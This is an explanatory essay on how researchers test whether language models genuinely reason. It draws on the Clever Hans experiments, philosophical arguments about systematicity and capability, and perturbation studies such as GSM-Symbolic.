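# How to test whether an AI model can reason: transfer, robustness, compositionality and consistency

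## What has to be shown before a model is said to reason

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, may solve a logic puzzle by working out what follows from the premises, or because the puzzle closely resembles others in the text it learned from. The score is the same either way, but only the first method gives much reason to expect a right answer to an unfamiliar puzzle. Researchers who test for reasoning therefore want to know how a model arrives at its right answers. Psychologists faced the same difficulty more than a century ago with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintentional cues from the people questioning him.

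### Clever Hans

Hans was a horse who belonged to Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher in Berlin, and answered questions by tapping a forefoot. By the summer of 1904 he seemed able to add, read numerals, tell the time, name the weekday of a given date and pick out the note that spoiled a chord. He did this for strangers too, with von Osten absent, which made simple fraud unlikely. In September a commission of thirteen men, including a circus manager who knew the usual ways of signalling to an animal, watched Hans and found no tricks. The commission was only trying to find out whether anyone was helping him on purpose, but many people took its report to mean that he could think.

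*Clever Hans* (1907), by the psychologist Oskar Pfungst, describes the controlled tests that followed that autumn. Pfungst varied whether the questioner knew the answer. He showed Hans cards with numerals on them, and in some trials nobody present could see the card. Hans tapped the right number in 98% of the 42 trials in which the questioner knew it, and in 8% of the 49 in which he did not. For addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst another, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right, but 29 of 31 when the two men repeated the problems knowing the totals. Pfungst alternated the two kinds of trial, so tiredness or sulking could not explain the difference.

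Pfungst also varied whether Hans could see the questioner. Hans got 89% of answers right with the questioner in view, but only 6% when he wore large blinders and the questioner was certainly out of sight. Pfungst found the signal by watching von Osten closely. After asking a question, von Osten bent slightly forward, and the horse began to tap. When the taps reached the expected number, von Osten unknowingly jerked his head slightly upward, and the horse stopped. Other successful questioners did much the same. Pfungst could make Hans fail by suppressing the movement, or tap any number he chose by making it deliberately.

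Watching Hans give more correct answers would not have shown whether he could add, and Pfungst called observation under ordinary conditions "quite insufficient". An observation favours one hypothesis over another only to the extent that it is more probable under the first. Hans would tap the right sum when the questioner knew it and stood in view, whether he could add or was following head movements. Ordinary performances met both conditions, so a thousand more would have barely changed the odds between the two hypotheses. The hypotheses give different predictions only when the questioner doesn't know the answer or is hidden, so those conditions had to be set up deliberately.

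The test of whether the horse Hans needed visual signals could have misled everyone, because von Osten's first blinders were too small. In 39 of 108 trials, Pfungst could not tell whether Hans had peered round them, and Hans answered 72% of those correctly. Von Osten counted such trials as ones in which Hans could not see, which made it seem that Hans needed no visual signal.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that people who evaluate AI should think of other strategies that could produce the behaviour they see, and design control experiments to test for them. She considers this perhaps the most important principle of all, and one that AI evaluators largely ignore. She makes the argument in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, a written version of her 2025 keynote at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS.

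### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with very many adjustable values. During training, a computer runs the network on a large amount of text and adjusts the values so that the network gives a higher probability to the token (a word or part of a word) that actually comes next. Developers then usually train it further on examples of good answers and on people's ratings. To answer a question, the network computes a probability for every possible next token, the program picks one and adds it to the text, and the network runs again on the longer text.

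Each of these runs, or forward passes, goes through a fixed number of layers. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) explains that a single pass therefore cannot in general carry out a procedure whose number of steps has to grow with the size of the problem. A chain of thought, the intermediate text a model writes before its final answer, gets round this limit because each new pass can read the partial results of earlier ones. The paper cites a theoretical result that an idealised network allowed to write t(n) steps on an input of length n can simulate any computation of t(n) steps on a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. This result assumes that the network has the right parameter values and does not establish whether training produces them.

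Researchers first got models to write chains of thought by prompting them. They put a worked example before the question or, as Mitchell recounts in an earlier essay, *Can Large Language Models Reason?*, added "Let's think step by step". A reasoning model writes a long chain without such a prompt. Its developers usually train it to do this by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and the kinds of text that ended in a correct answer become more likely.

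### Right answers without reasoning

A shortcut is a way of getting right answers on a test without the ability the test is meant to measure. Nwadike and colleagues give an example from a multiple-choice test of common sense, in which Sammy wants to go where the people are and the options include a race track, the desert and "populated areas". A model can pick the right option from the association between "people" and "populated areas" alone, with no chain of inference. Hans's head-watching was a shortcut in this sense, though it was also a real and rather impressive skill.

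Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data, which lets the model reproduce an answer from memory. Nwadike and colleagues distinguish this from a milder case, in which the training data contain many other problems of the same type. A model trained on 3 school word problems of a certain kind may have to work out the fourth, while a model trained on 10,000 may only have to complete a familiar pattern. So it seems that nobody can tell from a question alone whether answering it takes reasoning, because that depends on what the solver has already seen, which outsiders do not know for most commercial models.

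Psychologists and linguists distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance, the behaviour that shows it on a given occasion. A student who understands long division may make a mistake in an exam, and a model may miscopy a digit late in a long calculation. In these cases performance understates competence, whereas a shortcut makes performance overstate it. An evaluator would like to establish a capability, meaning what a system can reliably do across a family of problems, rather than its score on particular items. A test has construct validity to the degree that it measures the ability its designers say it measures. Mitchell argues that most AI benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions on which developers compare models, have little construct validity, because scores on them predict real-world performance poorly.

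### What counts as reasoning

Definitions of reasoning differ, and the choice of definition affects what a test should measure. In *Can Large Language Models Reason?* Mitchell uses the word to cover deduction, induction, abduction (inference to the best explanation), analogy, common sense and other systematic ways of solving problems. She adds that reasoning normally involves abstraction, so someone who can reason about addition can add any two numbers, not only 23 and 37.

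Nwadike and colleagues define reasoning more narrowly, as a search for a chain of intermediate concepts that connects a question to its answer. In their formal version, a system starts from a problem x and passes through states s₁ = f₁(x), s₂ = f₂(s₁) and so on, until a stopping test H(x, sₖ) is true. Both the choice of each step and the number of steps k must depend on the problem and on what the search has found so far. By that standard, a model that answers in a single forward pass would hardly count as reasoning, however general its method, though it might under the umbrella definition.

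For most experiments, reasoning can be defined as reaching a conclusion from given information by steps that depend on how the pieces of information relate to each other, regardless of topic or wording. The steps may be written out or take place inside the network. People do not always meet this standard. Mitchell notes in the same essay that many psychological studies find that people reason better about familiar situations than unfamiliar ones. She also reports the view that memorisation and reasoning lie on a continuum and can coexist in one system. If that is right, experiments should measure how far a model's answers depend on the relations between pieces of information, and a simple yes or no will often be the wrong way to report the result.

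### The four criteria

*Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta et al., version 2, 24 November 2025) sets out four marks of a genuine cognitive capability. Li, Kargupta and colleagues labelled the kinds of mental operation that appear in the written reasoning of large language models (LLMs), but conceded that they could not confirm whether the patterns they found came from genuine cognitive mechanisms or from shortcuts. Training does not help to separate the two because it rewards outcomes, not the process behind them.

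On their account, a genuine capability transfers systematically to new material, withstands irrelevant changes, combines with other capabilities, and produces consistent answers. They trace these ideas to two older works. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn questioned in 1988 whether neural networks could explain why thought is systematic, and the psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed in 1983 that people draw analogies by carrying a structure of relations from one subject to another.

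Li and colleagues present transfer, robustness, compositionality and consistency as functional properties, meaning that they concern how a system behaves when something changes. To test for them, a researcher has to deliberately change the problem, the training data, the written reasoning or the network and see what the answer depends on. Reading a model's correct answers, or its fluent explanations of them, is more like watching von Osten's horse Hans tap out correct answers, which did not reveal that he was relying on his questioners' cues.

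A later version of the paper replaces this passage with five other open challenges, including how models formulate vague problems, how they choose a strategy, and whether written reasoning reflects the computation that produced the answer. To test the last of these, it still proposes changing the outcome of a checking step in the text and seeing whether the answer changes. It also keeps logical coherence and compositionality in its list of properties that valid reasoning must have. Even so, the set of four, which draws on older ideas, is a proposal from one version of one paper and not an agreed standard.

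A small problem can show what each criterion requires. Amy is in front of Bob, and Bob is in front of Cal. Is Amy in front of Cal? The answer is yes, but a system could say yes only because most questions of this type have that answer, because Amy comes first in the text, or because the names are in alphabetical order.

| Criterion | Meaning | The problem, changed | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
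| Systematic transfer | Success on problems with the same structure as familiar ones but different content or notation | The flid weighs more than the gop, and the gop weighs more than the zel. Does the flid weigh more than the zel? | Yes |
| Robustness to irrelevant perturbation | The same correct answer when only details that do not bear on it change | Bob, who has a red umbrella, is in front of Cal. Amy is in front of Bob. Is Amy in front of Cal? | Yes |
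| Compositionality | Solving a complex problem by combining abilities that also work separately and in other combinations | Amy is in front of Bob, and Bob is in front of Cal. Amy and Cal change places. Who is at the front now? | Cal |
| Internal consistency | Agreement among answers to logically related questions | Given the original two sentences: Is Cal behind Amy? Is Cal in front of Amy? | Yes, then no |

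A system that answers yes to every question would pass the transfer and robustness items here, so a good experiment also includes changes that should alter the answer. For example, "Amy is the mother of Beth, and Beth is the mother of Cal. Is Amy the mother of Cal?" has nearly the same wording as those items, but the answer is no because "mother of", unlike "in front of", is not transitive.

Failure on the item about changing places means little until the experimenter has checked that the system can order three people, and can swap two of them, when each task is given alone. If it does each task correctly nine times in ten, independent errors alone would lower its combined score to about 81%. A system can also be consistent and still be wrong. If it has the whole queue backwards, it will get both of the last questions wrong without contradicting itself.

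The criteria overlap in places. For example, replacing the names Amy, Bob and Cal with Priya, Tom and Xu could count as changing an irrelevant detail or as a small transfer.

### What an experimenter can change

Pfungst could change how he himself moved his head, what the questioner knew and what the horse saw. Experimenters who work on language models can intervene in four places.

- They can change the problem, as in the table, and compare the answers. This works on any model that accepts questions, including commercial ones whose makers disclose little. The weak point is that a question which looks new to the experimenter may not be new to the model.
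- They can change the training data. A researcher who trains a model from scratch can leave out, say, every queue of three people and then test the model on exactly those. The researcher then knows what the model has and has not met, though the cost of training usually keeps such models small.
- They can change the written reasoning. An experimenter might insert the false step "so Bob is in front of Amy" into a chain of thought and let the model continue. If the final answer stays the same, it probably did not depend on that step.
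- They can change the network, by altering the internal values it computes while it processes the problem. If some pattern of values stands for Amy's place at the front, exchanging it for the pattern that stands for Cal's should reverse the answer. This requires access to the inside of the model.

Li and colleagues list three methods for studying the underlying process: probing, causal interventions, and mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out which parts of a network do what. In probing, a researcher trains a small separate program to read a piece of information, such as who stands in front, from the network's internal values. If the program succeeds, the information is present, but because probing changes nothing in the network, it can't show whether the network uses that information to answer. To find out, someone has to alter the information and see what happens to the answer,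 as Pfungst did when he jerked his head on purpose.

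## Philosophical arguments for and against the four criteria

Pfungst showed that the horse Hans was not reasoning by finding conditions in which Hans failed. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that would pass every conversational test without being intelligent. If he is right, no test of behaviour can prove that a system reasons, including tests of transfer, robustness, compositionality and consistency.

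### A machine that stores every conversation

Block was arguing against the mathematician Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to judge a machine's intelligence by whether it could pass for a person in a typed conversation. Suppose the conversation lasts an hour.

1. Two parties can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite, though enormous.
2. Programmers go through all of them and keep the ones in which the machine's side is sensible.
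3. When the judge types an opening line, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with that line and types the next line in it.
4. When the judge replies, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with all three lines so far and types the fourth. It carries on like this until the hour is up.

If a judge reworded a puzzle, added an irrelevant detail, combined two tasks or asked the same thing backwards, the machine would respond as a sensible person would. It would therefore meet all four criteria, even though it only searches for a match and its programmers did the thinking beforehand.

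Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it, a doctrine he called psychologism. On this view, two systems could respond identically to every actual or possible input while only one of them is intelligent. He later pointed out that ordinary descriptions of behaviour already contain claims about its causes. The motions of someone throwing a ball might, with a different mental cause, be a dance to shake off ants. Similarly, calling a model's output a deduction makes a claim about how the model produced it.

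Critics have replied that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence. This objection has some merit, since a table built for an hour of conversation would have no reply to give in the sixty-first minute, though the programmers could always build a longer one.

Nobody could build even the one-hour version. If the judge had only 1,000 sensible things to type at each of 30 turns, the table would need about 10⁹⁰ entries, and the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. A real system has to use regularities in its task instead of storing every case. For example, a model could easily memorise the sums of all 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, but there are about 8 × 10³⁹ such pairs of twenty-digit numbers. A system that reliably adds randomly chosen pairs of twenty-digit numbers must therefore have some general method.

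The method may still be a poor one. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) cites work from 2019 on BERT, an early language model that scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. BERT succeeded largely by using crude rules, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises, and it did worse on examples designed to make those rules fail. So a system too small to store every answer may still rely on a mixture of memory and rules of thumb. But such a mixture will fail on some inputs, and an experimenter can look for them. Block's argument therefore still allows behavioural tests to provide fairly strong evidence about real systems, though not proof.

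Psychologism can also lead people to skip the experiments, on the grounds that a language model only predicts the next token and so cannot be reasoning. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) reply that predicting the word after "Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" can itself be a logic problem. The training objective does not reveal how the model solves it. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, Millière and Buckner (2024) call dismissing reasoning on such grounds the Re-description Fallacy. The terms "next-token prediction" and "matrix multiplication" describe what every language model does, whatever causal mechanism is at work inside it.

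### John loves Mary

The best-known argument for compositionality comes from Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 critique of neural networks as models of the mind. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. A tourist who has memorised a sentence from a phrasebook may be unable to rearrange it, but someone who speaks the language can. Fodor and Pylyshyn explained this ability by supposing that thoughts have parts, which keep their meanings when they change places. A mind that has the parts and can combine them can therefore think both thoughts.

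The same holds for inference. A person who can conclude "it is raining" from "it is raining and it is cold" can do the same with any two statements joined by "and", because the inference depends on that word. Wu (2026) points out in *The Reasoning Error About Reasoning* that "all dogs are mammals" and "all mammals are dogs" contain the same words, and that a system insensitive to their arrangement would draw seriously wrong conclusions from either.

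The philosopher Gareth Evans had argued for a similar requirement a few years earlier, which he called the generality constraint. If a person can think that Amy is tall and that Bob is hungry, they must also be able to think that Amy is hungry and that Bob is tall. Evans exempted combinations that make no sense. He meant this as a condition on having thoughts at all, so a system that could handle "Amy is hungry" but never "Bob is hungry" would lack the concept of hunger. Fodor and Pylyshyn treated systematicity as a fact about minds that a theory had to explain, so a system without it would be an unusual mind or a poor model of ours.

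They objected that a neural network could be built to represent both sentences about John and Mary, but could just as well be built to represent only one of them, so the architecture does not explain why people always manage both. A network that implemented a system of symbols could always manage both, but then the symbols would provide the explanation.

Paul Smolensky, a leading defender of the network approach, which goes by the name of connectionism, replied that networks can have compositional structure without symbols. In the scheme he developed, a network represents John and Mary by lists of numbers, **j** and **m**, and the roles of lover and beloved by two more, **a** and **b**. Adding **j** and **m** gives the same total in either order, which loses the information about who loves whom. Smolensky's network first binds each person to a role by the tensor product (⊗), which multiplies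 every number in one list by every number in the other:

- John loves Mary: **j** ⊗ **a** + **m** ⊗ **b**
- Mary loves John: **m** ⊗ **a** + **j** ⊗ **b**

The two differ by (**j** − **m**) ⊗ (**a** − **b**), which is zero only if the two people or the two roles have the same list. The network can distinguish the sentences even though no single part of it holds a symbol for John. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied that this shows how a network could be systematic, but not why it would have to be.

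That last dispute matters less to someone testing a finished model than it did to the people who took part in it, because an experimenter can find out whether a trained network handles both sentences. Wu likewise sets aside the question of symbols and asks what the representations allow a system to do.

A more awkward objection is that human thought is only partly systematic, so if reasoning required perfect systematicity, people could not reason. People are more willing to accept an invalid argument when they find its conclusion believable, although the content has no bearing on validity. They also make worse deductions when their working memory is overloaded, and Wu suggests this is because they lose track of what a term meant a few steps earlier.

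One reply is that these are performance failures that leave competence intact, and Wu notes that people do better when they reason carefully and have some training in logic. Millière and Buckner are more cautious, because a claim that a limitation hid the real ability needs independent support, which researchers rarely provide even for humans. It seems better to treat systematicity as a matter of degree.

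### Analogy and coherence

The case for transfer owes most to Gentner's structure-mapping theory of 1983. In her standard example, a student learns that an atom is like the solar system. The student matches the nucleus with the sun and the electrons with the planets, then carries over relations, such as one thing revolving around another, but not properties of single objects, such as the sun's heat and colour. Relations that belong to a connected system carry over most readily. For example, the sun's attraction for a planet helps to cause the planet's orbit, so the student tends to carry over both relations together.

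On this theory, transfer is good evidence because it keeps the relations the same while changing the surface details. If a model has learned what follows from "in front of", it should manage the same inference for "heavier than", even with different nouns. If it has learned only which words tend to accompany which answers, it loses the words it depends on. But the theory doesn't imply that a reasoner will spot every shared structure. Wu cites research finding that children begin with surface similarity and attend to deeper relations later. Wu also cites a view of analogy as a compromise among several soft constraints. A missed analogy may mean that the solver never noticed the likeness.

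The argument for consistency comes from theories of what it is to have beliefs, two of which Grzankowski and colleagues mention. On the first, associated with Donald Davidson and David Lewis, having a mind means being interpretable as a largely rational creature with largely true beliefs. If someone says that Amy is in front of Bob, then that Bob is in front of Amy, and sees no problem, a listener will wonder whether the person means something else by "in front of" before concluding that they believe both claims. On the second, Daniel Dennett's, ascribing a belief to a system is justified if it helps predict what the system does. If a model puts Amy at the front under one wording and at the back under another, ascribing to it the belief that she is at the front does little to help predict its answers.

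Neither view demands complete consistency, which no finite reasoner could guarantee. Beliefs built from 100 independent simple claims allow 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of true and false, or about 10³⁰. A machine that checked a billion combinations a second would need about 40 trillion years to check them all. We can ask that a reasoner's beliefs mostly fit together and that it does something about contradictions when they are found. Li and colleagues make the similar point that people's efforts to restore consistency affect how they revise their picture of a situation.

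### What it is to have a capability

If a record of right answers is not enough to establish a capability, we still need an account of what a capability is. Harding and Sharadin begin with Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. Testing him on a single vase would prove little, because he might guess. Failure in a dim room would also prove little, because bad light does not remove an expert's skill. Even a long run of successes could mislead, because Kevin may have memorised the labels of these particular vases, or he may be picking out those in the worst condition, which happen to be the forgeries.

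Harding and Sharadin base their proposal on an old philosophical analysis of human abilities, in which, roughly, a person can do something if they would succeed on trying. In their version, a model has a capability if there are some conditions in which, over many questions, it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as directed at the task. These conditions include the wording of the prompt and the procedure for picking tokens. They call producing such output "trying" for convenience, and do not mean that the model has a will.

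They also offer a behavioural test of whether an output is directed at a task. The output should change when the experimenter changes something that matters to the task, and stay the same when the change is irrelevant. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, then asks for 23 + 34. The model outputs 57, which is correct. But if the user changes 23 to 24, the model still outputs 57, so it was not adding. If the instruction had been to pick a random number between 50 and 60, the model might also have output 57 by chance, but replacing "+" with "plus" would probably have changed its answer.

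This account concerns what a model would do in circumstances that may never have come up, so manipulation is the natural test. An experimenter has to create those circumstances, as Pfungst did, and should choose ones in which, for example, adding and repeating a requested number lead to different outputs. Millière and Buckner describe a matching idea about causes, the interventionist theory, on which X directly causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y, or its probability, while everything else stays fixed. On that theory, the same reasoning applies inside the network.

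Harding and Sharadin propose discarding every output that fails the test of "trying" and counting successes among the rest, which can produce a high success rate from a small share of the questions. If an evaluator discards the outputs for 950 of 1,000 questions and 48 of the remaining 50 are correct, the success rate is 96%, but it covers only 5% of the questions. They acknowledge this danger and advise wariness when a model "tries" on only a narrow range of questions. It can also be hard to say which changes to an input are irrelevant. In translation, for instance, almost any change matters.

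Two later definitions include stability more directly. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) requires a model's average score over a range of questions q and prompts p to reach a baseline τ (E[m(q, p)] ≥ τ) and to stay there under minor changes of meaning in both. Under this definition, fragile success does not count as capability. However, a model that does perfectly on familiar material and fails on the rest may have the same average as one that is right half the time everywhere. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) addresses this by sorting questions into "slices" that share the same conditions and looking for a stable pattern in each. It treats one failed item as an observation rather than a diagnosis, since the wording may have been ambiguous or the scoring program may have misread the answer.

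A capability in this sense need not involve reasoning. Harding and Sharadin accept that if Kevin had memorised every Ming vase, or had a rule of thumb that worked on all of them, it would be fair to say that he could detect forgeries. Their behavioural test cannot distinguish between two processes that always give the same results, so Block's machine would pass it. This limitation does not matter to someone who only wants to know whether the next answer will be right. Harding and Sharadin suggest that researchers may have to look inside the system and alter its internal representations to find out whether it reasons.

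### Necessary, sufficient or only evidence

Block's machine shows that meeting all four criteria is not sufficient for reasoning. A pocket calculator is a more familiar example. It handles numbers it has never processed before, chains operations, and gives the same result for 3 + 4 as for 4 + 3. It does well on all four criteria within arithmetic, but few people would call it a reasoner. Success on the four criteria in a narrow field is a sign of a general procedure, which may or may not count as reasoning.

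If people reason, the four criteria in their strict form are not necessary for reasoning either, because people fall short of every one. It is more plausible that a reasoner must meet each criterion to some degree over some range of problems. A system that got every question right when it had stored the answer, and every new question wrong, would not be reasoning under any of the definitions that Mitchell or Nwadike and colleagues offer. But nobody has said how much transfer or consistency is enough, and intuitive judgements are a poor basis for a pass mark.

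The four criteria can still serve as evidence of reasoning. But a correct answer to a reworded question is almost no evidence if the most likely shortcut would have produced it too. The same was true of the horse Hans's correct answers when he could see his questioner, because he could pick up cues from the questioner's movements. Failures also have to be weighed against other possible explanations.

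### The Robustness Strategy

Critics of language models often argue from failure. Grzankowski and colleagues call this the Robustness Strategy and introduce it with a student who does well in arithmetic tests set by one tutor and no better than chance in tests set by anyone else. The tutor starts to suspect that the student has been cheating, or has memorised questions that the tutor keeps reusing. Applied to a model, the inference has three steps:

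1. If the model has a certain capability, it should perform robustly on every type of task for which that capability is enough.
2. The model fails on some task of that type.
3. So we should be less confident that it has the capability, which no longer best explains its successes.

The conclusion is rightly about confidence, because the second step allows for many explanations. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model with the capability would fail a reworded question 10% of the time and a model relying on a shortcut would fail it 60% of the time. After one failure, someone who began with even odds should put the chance that the model has the capability at about 14%. If the rewording were so awkward that even a capable model would fail half the time, the same failure would lower the chance only to about 45%.

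The first limit Grzankowski and colleagues place on the strategy is of this kind. Language models became notorious for miscounting the r's in "strawberry". A model may receive the word as three tokens, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", without direct access to the letters, so its error is more a problem of perception than of reasoning.

Human errors provide a second reason for caution. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although the Ark was Noah's. Models have made a similar mistake with an old riddle in which a boy's father dies in a crash and a surgeon then says "that boy is my son". The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some models kept giving this answer after users changed the riddle so that the mother died. We do not conclude from the Ark question that people cannot reason, so we should not conclude from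 the riddle alone that models cannot. The mistake is still quite good evidence that a model was not reasoning about the riddle on that occasion.

The third limit concerns contamination. A critic wants to show that the model fails on new questions, but it is unclear how new they have to be. Changing the names in a familiar story may leave it close enough to the training data for the model to recall the answer. A completely different story may call for knowledge or skills that the original did not. Grzankowski and colleagues think the critic should be able to say where the threshold lies, but doubt that this is easy.

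Finally, whether a machine has a capability depends on how finely the capability is defined. People usually feel uncomfortable when evidence contradicts their beliefs. If belief requires that discomfort, a machine without it has no beliefs, but on a very loose definition even a chess computer has them. Researchers therefore have to decide which features of the human version are essential before they can count a failure against a capability.

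These limits weaken hasty uses of the strategy, but if a model's defenders could invoke them freely, no evidence could count against any model. Each excuse should therefore yield a testable prediction. If tokens explain the strawberry error, a model should count correctly when it receives the letters separately, and if it still miscounts, the excuse fails. A pattern of failures across many wordings, with each such excuse tested and ruled out, would be strong evidence that the model lacks the capability. Published demonstrations that consist of one mistake do not provide such evidence.

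### Different demands for different kinds of reasoning

Wu argues that different kinds of reasoning have different requirements, and sets out four properties that overlap only partly with the criteria of Li and colleagues. Operability is the capacity to pick out and change one part of a representation without changing the rest. Consistency, in Wu's sense, means that a term keeps its meaning throughout a chain of inference, which is narrower than agreement among answers. Structural preservation means that each step preserves the relations in the premises. Compositionality means that the arrangement of the parts contributes to the meaning of the whole.

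| Kind of reasoning | What its ordinary forms require, according to Wu |
|---|---|
| Induction, from instances to a generalisation | A little operability |
| Analogy | Operability and some structural preservation |
| Cause and effect | Operability, consistency and some structural preservation |
| Deduction | All four, in full |
| Formal logic | All four at their strictest, with explicit rules |

Wu presents the four properties as necessary but not sufficient for deduction, since memory, attention and knowledge also matter. The main boundary lies between causal reasoning and deduction. An inductive guess that is right 95% of the time is excellent, but a deduction is supposed to guarantee its conclusion. If each step independently has a 95% chance of being correct, a chain of five steps is correct about 77% of the time, a chain of ten about 60% and a chain of twenty about 36%. Wu infers that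 more data and computing power will not make a statistical system deduce reliably unless its representations also change in kind.

The arithmetic depends on errors going uncorrected. If a model checked each step and corrected nine in ten errors without introducing new ones, each step would be right 99.5% of the time and a chain of twenty steps about 90% of the time. Wu replies that such checking may itself rest on heuristics. That may be true, but it makes it harder to infer from a falling score that a model lacks the four properties.

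A deeper problem with the claim about scale is that, for Wu, any kind of training might give a system the four properties, and this counts as the required change whenever it happens. If a larger model did deduce reliably, a defender of the claim could say that its representations must have changed in the required way. The claim is empty unless someone can measure the properties separately from success at deduction. The evidence Wu cites against current models also stops at about DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025.

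Wu predicts that disrupting a single property will harm some kinds of reasoning more than others, which suggests a better test. For example, an experimenter could use a word such as "bank" in slightly different senses in two premises. This should harm a model's deductions but leave its inductive generalisations largely intact, because only deduction depends on the word keeping exactly the same meaning across premises.

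## Experiments that change details of a problem

A simple way to look for a shortcut is to take a problem that a model gets right, change a detail and ask again. Some changes should not affect the answer, or at least not the method of reaching it. For example, an experimenter can rename the characters, change the numbers but keep the formula, reorder the premises or add an irrelevant sentence. Other equally small changes make a different answer correct, as when users altered the surgeon riddle so that the mother died in the crash.

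An experiment needs both irrelevant changes, which leave the correct answer the same, and relevant changes, which alter it. Irrelevant changes alone cannot expose a model that always answers yes, or one that has memorised the solution to a famous puzzle, because that solution is still right when the characters' names change. It fails only when the puzzle changes so that a different solution is needed. Only irrelevant changes can expose a model that is confused by unusual wording, because it may still solve an altered puzzle in ordinary wording. Giving credit only when a model gets both the original and the altered version right guards against models that always answer yes or rely on a memorised solution.

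### Variants from a template

GSM8K is a benchmark of more than 8,000 school math problems that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. It is so popular that its questions may well have ended up in training data. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 of its test questions into templates that a computer can use to generate many variants of each.

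One of their problems concerns a phone booth that charges $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that. A 60-minute call costs 10 × 0.60 + 50 × 0.50 = $31. A template for this problem could replace the numbers with variables, so that a call of m minutes costs p a minute for the first n minutes and q a minute for the rest:

cost = n × p + (m − n) × q, where q < p and n < m

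The two conditions keep the story sensible. If the computer picks n = 15, p = 0.80, q = 0.40 and m = 45, the new answer is 12 + 12 = $24. The answer is different, but anyone who understood the first problem can solve the second in the same way. The computer can also swap names, foods and currencies.

Mirzadeh and colleagues generated 50 versions of each question, making 50 test sets of 100 questions. They tested 25 models, most of them small, giving each eight worked examples and letting it write a chain of thought. Scores varied from set to set, by more than 12 percentage points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was near the top of the range of scores on the variants, or above it. The researchers suggested contamination as one explanation, and more broadly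 that models match a question to similar ones in their training data. However, the drop from the original questions to the variants was negligible for GPT-4o, one of the strongest models they tested.

They also made problems longer. In one version, the phone charge falls again to $0.30 after 25 minutes, which brings the cost of the original call down to $24. Another version also adds a 25% discount on bills over $10, which reduces the cost to $18. Accuracy fell by more with each extra clause, which they took as a sign that models were not reasoning formally. But a relevant extra clause makes the problem harder, so these results are weak evidence about robustness. A clause can also add several steps. To apply the discount, a model has to add up the bill, compare it with $10 and then multiply.

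At about the same time, Srivastava and colleagues (2024) used a similar method to make a functional version of MATH, another benchmark of mathematics problems, in which code generates the variants. Mirzadeh and colleagues also cite the Alice in Wonderland problems of Nezhurina and colleagues (2024) as evidence that models' reasoning is fragile even on simple tasks.

### Sampling error and harder sums

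Chance alone can produce a spread of 12 or 15 points between a model's scores on different test sets. If a model has an 80% chance of getting each question right, its score on 100 independent questions has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 points. The best and worst of 50 such scores would typically differ by about 18 points. At 90%, they would differ by about 13 points. Such a spread therefore adds little information beyond the average score.

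The drop from the original questions to the variants is better evidence, but still weaker than it looks. The original score comes from only 100 questions, so it has a sampling error of several points. If each model's original score were equally likely to be above or below its scores on the variants, 21 or more of the 25 models would score higher on the originals about once in 2,200 tries. That would be convincing if the 25 results were independent, but all the models answered the same 100 questions. If those questions were slightly easier than their variants, nearly every model would show a drop.

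*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-evaluates 20 open-weight models. Its statistical method accounts for differences in difficulty between questions, so 50 versions of one hard problem don't count as 50 separate pieces of evidence. The paper concludes that many of the reported drops are statistically weak and that biases in the dataset explain part of them, although it also identifies some specific failures. An earlier critique, *Towards more rigorous evaluations*, points out that the largest open-weight model in the original study was only medium-sized, with 27 billion parameters, and that the rest had 9 billion or fewer. A general conclusion about language models therefore seems too strong, even for models from 2024. The suspicion of contamination in particular models, such as those in the Phi family, is somewhat better supported, because their scores fell more than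 others did.

New numbers might also make the arithmetic harder. Multiplying 17 by 0.83 is harder than multiplying 10 by 0.60, and a model that gets the harder calculation wrong may still have understood the problem. To address this, Mirzadeh and colleagues kept the numbers close to the original ranges, and they report that models' arithmetic stays accurate over the wider ranges they used. This is a reasonable reply, though a model that does isolated calculations well may still make mistakes in a longer one. A more direct check would be to give the model only the calculation from each variant it got wrong. If it fails there too, the variant has exposed weak arithmetic rather than a failure to understand what the problem required.

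### Is the extra sentence irrelevant?

The best-known result in *GSM-Symbolic* is that models do worse when a problem includes an irrelevant sentence. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Both o1-mini, an early reasoning model, and the much smaller Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Every model scored lower on GSM-NoOp, a set of such problems, than it did without the extra sentences. Phi-3-mini's score fell by more than 65%, and even o1-preview, the strongest reasoning model in the study, showed a significant decline.

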